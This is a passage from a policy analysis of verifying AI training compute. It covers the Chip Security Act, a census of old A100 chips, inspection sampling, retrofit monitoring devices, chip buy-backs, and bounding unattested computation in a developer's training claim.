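| Waiting | Nothing | Every old chip that still works | No end date |

### A cutoff date for new chips

A government could announce a date after which it will accept only training runs done entirely on attesting chips. Honest developers would then move their A100s to other jobs or sell them. The government could also stop the unattested stock from growing by banning sales of new data-centre chips that do not attest, though neither rule would reveal a hidden cluster.

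How quickly a sales ban takes effect depends on how fast the world's computing power grows. If it keeps growing 2.6× a year and no old chips are retired, chips made after the cutoff will provide 62% of it after one year, 85% after two and 94% after three. At 1.3× a year, they would provide only 54% after three years. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 2–5 years also includes the time to design and test more secure chips.

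They think such chips may be necessary because existing ones are probably not secure against the most capable states. Anyone who extracted an H100's private key could fake the chip's reports, and it is unclear how well the chip protects that key. A cutoff that allowed the H100's level of security might therefore accept reports that a determined government could forge. A stricter cutoff would add every H100 to the unattested remainder.

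### Whether the Chip Security Act reaches chips already sold

The closest thing to a cutoff in US legislation is the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. It had not become law by early December 2026. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but its final text was not yet public.

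Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version from June, would require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips designed or marketed for data centres when someone exports them or transfers them abroad. The table applies this version to older hardware, assuming that A100s stay in the export-control categories the amendment lists.

| Situation | What the June version would require |
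|---|---|
| An A100 in a US data centre | Nothing |
| An A100 already abroad that stays with the same user | No mechanism, but the Commerce Department may check and record its owner and location |
| An A100 already abroad that goes to a new user | A mechanism, once the rule takes effect |
| A used A100 that someone exports after the rule takes effect | A mechanism |
| A gaming card | Nothing |

The Act would therefore apply to an old chip only when someone moved or transferred it abroad, or when Commerce chose to check on it. It would also leave out most of the world's stock, since the United States has received an estimated 72% of computing power since 2022.

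For the chips it does cover, the Act is about location. A mechanism could be an on-site audit, software that estimates a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing its replies, or a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for. The text calls these statements "attestations", but they are not signed evidence from a device. None of these mechanisms would show what a chip had computed. An A100 would probably need an audit or a company statement, because it has no supported way to sign its replies to a server.

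The Semiconductor Industry Association called location tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, claims that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, so his account was weak evidence at first. It is more believable now that NVIDIA has announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the US must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland says can track the location of processors for government audits.

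The June version of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce a year to require location checks, up from 180 days in the original bill from Huizenga's office (*Chip Security Act*, 2025). Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. He also objects that Commerce may keep a record of exported chips but doesn't have to. This objection seems the most important for an inspector, because a compulsory record would be a good start on a census.

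### A census and its gaps

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips that draws on manufacturers' records and any government registries. NVIDIA could list the A100s it had made, and each buyer could report how many it still had and where the rest went. Inspectors would then subtract the chips that owners could account for from the total made to find how many were unaccounted for.

Aarne and Petrie expect a census to find most chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already require those companies to keep records. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) supports their point about records. It expects companies to have the information the Act demands "readily available", and Commerce to need only ten more staff to run the programme, at a cost of $12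 million through 2031.

Figures from Epoch AI support their point about concentration. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could cover more than two-thirds of it by dealing with these five companies.

A100s are probably less concentrated than that. NVIDIA sold most of them before 2023, and the five companies' share has risen as they have bought newer chips, so their share of A100s may be closer to 63%, or lower. Resale also spreads the chips among more owners. Epoch AI warns that its ownership data are weaker for the years before 2023.

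The next table shows how complete a census would have to be. It starts from the 1.02 million A100s and A800s that NVIDIA sold in 2022 and 2023 and assumes 35% utilisation.

| Share the census accounts for | Chips missing | FLOP the missing chips could perform in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 377,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 71% | 296,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 90% | 102,000 | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 99% | 10,200 | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
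| 99.9% | 1,020 | 9.6 × 10²³ |

The census would have to account for about 99% of the chips to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP from these numbers alone. That is a worst case, because many of the missing chips would be in landfill and the rest would have many owners. But without destruction records, inspectors couldn't tell a scrapped A100 from a hidden one.

Aarne and Petrie concede that a census could not find everything, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records. They hope to shrink the gap until it is comparable to other marginal sources of computing power, such as consumer chips. High-end gaming cards probably hold nearly five times as much computing power as all the A100s and A800s in the table, so a census could meet that standard even if it missed every A100 and A800.

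Government records can also mislead inspectors who treat approved sales as deliveries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

Small owners are another likely gap, which is one reason to set the registration threshold low. If owners with fewer than 1,000 A100s were exempt, eleven owners just below the limit could together perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Aarne and Petrie point out that a large registry would cost little to run. It would also let governments add stricter oversight later if the chips proved more dangerous than expected.

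### Inspecting the clusters that remain

Inspectors can check a register without counting every chip. Suppose a data centre lists 20,000 A100s but has secretly moved 1% of them out. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They have to give little warning, or the owner can bring the chips back before the visit. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, which need not be random. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and guarded exits to stop anyone removing chips between visits.

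Counting A100s does not show what they are doing. Switching them off is the surest remedy, but it wastes useful machines. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a cluster into pods of, say, 128 chips, which could exchange data quickly within the pod but only slowly with anything outside it. A pod could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data, but it could not easily join other pods in a large training run. This would work on A100s because it needs only suitable network equipment, cameras and inspections.

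On its own, a pod of 128 A100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, around 1% of the EU's threshold. Whether pods could train a model together depends on how low inspectors set the limit on data leaving each pod. If each A100 generates 540 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the pod needs to send only about 2 megabits per second. At that speed, even with the compressed 4-bit updates used in training over the internet, sharing one update would take more than five hours for a model with 10 billion weights and more than two days for one with 100 billion.

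That would make training large models very slow, though Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that new methods could make the limit less effective. They also note that a strict limit would block legitimate work with images or video. The limit would not stop a pod from being used to generate training data for another cluster, since that is ordinary inference.

Inspections also miss sites that nobody declares. Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, and that twenty such clusters might together do the work of a 100,000-chip data centre. Searching for secret buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, but they recommend tracking the chips themselves for smaller sites.

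### Adding monitoring hardware to old machines

A retrofit would put a small secure computer next to a GPU or a whole server and seal both inside an enclosure that disables the GPU if anyone opens it. The added computer could count the GPU's operations, confirm its location or copy its memory to compare with the developer's records. It could also control which other chips the GPU exchanges data with.

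Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a device would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. They think this would be faster than redesigning the GPU, because the added computer can be slow and simple. But it would have to be secure against its owner, and rival governments would have to agree that it contained no hidden back door. Inspectors would also need physical access to every machine, and could retrofit only the machines they had found. Aarne and Petrie accordingly hope to recall and retrofit only "some fraction" of the chips after a census.

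A retrofit of A100s may come too late to be worthwhile. If 10% have left service each year, about 670,000 A100s and A800s will remain at the end of 2026. If the retrofit took three years from then, about 490,000 would be left when it ended, and perhaps only a year later many of those would stop earning more than they cost to run.

The case is stronger for GB200 and GB300 racks. They contain far more computing power, their owners will probably keep them for years, and software may not be able to supply the missing CPU evidence. Hopper servers with a suitable CPU need only new settings and updates, unless inspectors decide the chips' own security is too weak.

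### Buying back and destroying old chips

Governments could pay owners to give up their old chips. A reasonable price is what the owner would otherwise earn from them. If an A100's rental price starts at $1 an hour and falls as in the earlier example, its owner will earn just under $8,000 from it over the rest of its useful life. Buying 670,000 of them at that price would cost about $5.3 billion. That is a lot for an inspectorate, but only about 2% of what five large technology companies spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026.

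A trade-in might cost even less. About 86,000 B200s would provide the same computing power as those A100s, for roughly $3 billion plus the cost of servers. They would use much less electricity and could attest if the servers had suitable CPUs. The main difficulty would be getting the B200s during a shortage.

A buy-back would work much less well for Grace Blackwell racks. Replacing the 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs that NVIDIA had sold by October 2025 would cost nearly $90 billion at the price of a new B200, although not all of those GPUs have Grace hosts.

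Payment alone would not prove the chips were gone. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed chips with hardware guarantees to a trusted facility for destruction, and the same could work for A100s. The facility would check each chip's serial number against the census before destroying it, so that an owner could not report a chip as destroyed and keep it. A voluntary programme would still mostly attract owners with nothing to hide. It would mainly help by shrinking the legal stock, which would leave fewer chips for a hidden cluster and make a large purchase of used A100s easier to notice.

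### What waiting costs

Waiting costs nothing today and lets growth dilute the old chips' share, but until new chips attest, the stock of unattested chips that someone may later have to find, inspect or retrofit keeps growing. Chipmakers added about 12 million H100e of Blackwell computing power in the year to mid-2026. If only half of those GPUs went into Grace racks, that year added about 19 times as much unattested computing power as all the A100s and A800s in the count.

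Old chips also become harder to trace as owners resell them. Scher and Thiergart therefore include tracking existing chips among the jobs that governments should start before any agreement exists. Work on retrofits should also start before then, because the one to three years it takes begin only when someone starts developing the device.

### A training claim with a stated remainder

A developer can make a useful claim about a training run without getting rid of every unattested chip. It can declare the ones it has, and inspectors can calculate the most computing power those chips could have added to the run.

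Suppose a developer's attested chips performed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a run that lasted 100 days. The developer also declares 5,000 A100s that cannot attest. At their peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the A100s could have performed at most:

5,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 2.7% of the attested total. The A100s would probably have done only about a third of this in practice, but using peak speed means inspectors don't have to trust the developer's figures for utilisation. The claim would then be that attested chips did 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, and that the developer's other chips added at most 2.7% to that.

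| What the inspectors count | Most that it could have added | Compared with the attested total |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 A100s for 100 days at 35% utilisation | 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.9% |
| The same chips at peak speed | 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.7% |
| The same chips plus 1,000 rented H100s, all at peak speed | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.4% |
| 5,000 A100s for a year at peak speed | 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.8% |

The claim depends on a complete inventory. If inspectors would accept an unattested remainder of up to 5%, the developer could have about 4,300 more A100s than it declared and still be within that limit. Before relying on the claim, inspectors would need a census and inspections good enough to rule out a larger hidden stock.

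They would also need a limit on rented computing power. A developer that owns no A100s could still rent thousands of unattested chips from a cloud company. Customer records from the five largest owners would cover much of the market, but a developer could use a smaller provider or rent through another company. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A rule like that would not limit how much an American developer could rent at home.

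The A100s might have worked on the project long before the declared run began, so counting only the run's 100 days could leave out most of their contribution. Over a full year, they could have added as much as 9.8%.

A developer can tighten the bound. If inspectors sealed 4,000 of the A100s with their power off for the whole run, the other 1,000 could have added at most 0.5%. Destroying the 4,000 before the run would have the same effect.

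These percentages are reassuring only for very large runs. If the attested chips had performed only 10²⁵ FLOP, the same 5,000 A100s could in theory have done more training than the attested chips. The A100s could also have trained a separate model, which at 35% utilisation would reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about 210 days.

A correct bound limits how much unattested computation was done, but not how useful it was. If the 5,000 A100s spent the 100 days generating training data, they could produce about 23 trillion tokens using computation equal to only 0.3% of the attested total. The developer's claim would be true even if most of the model's training data came from those GPUs.
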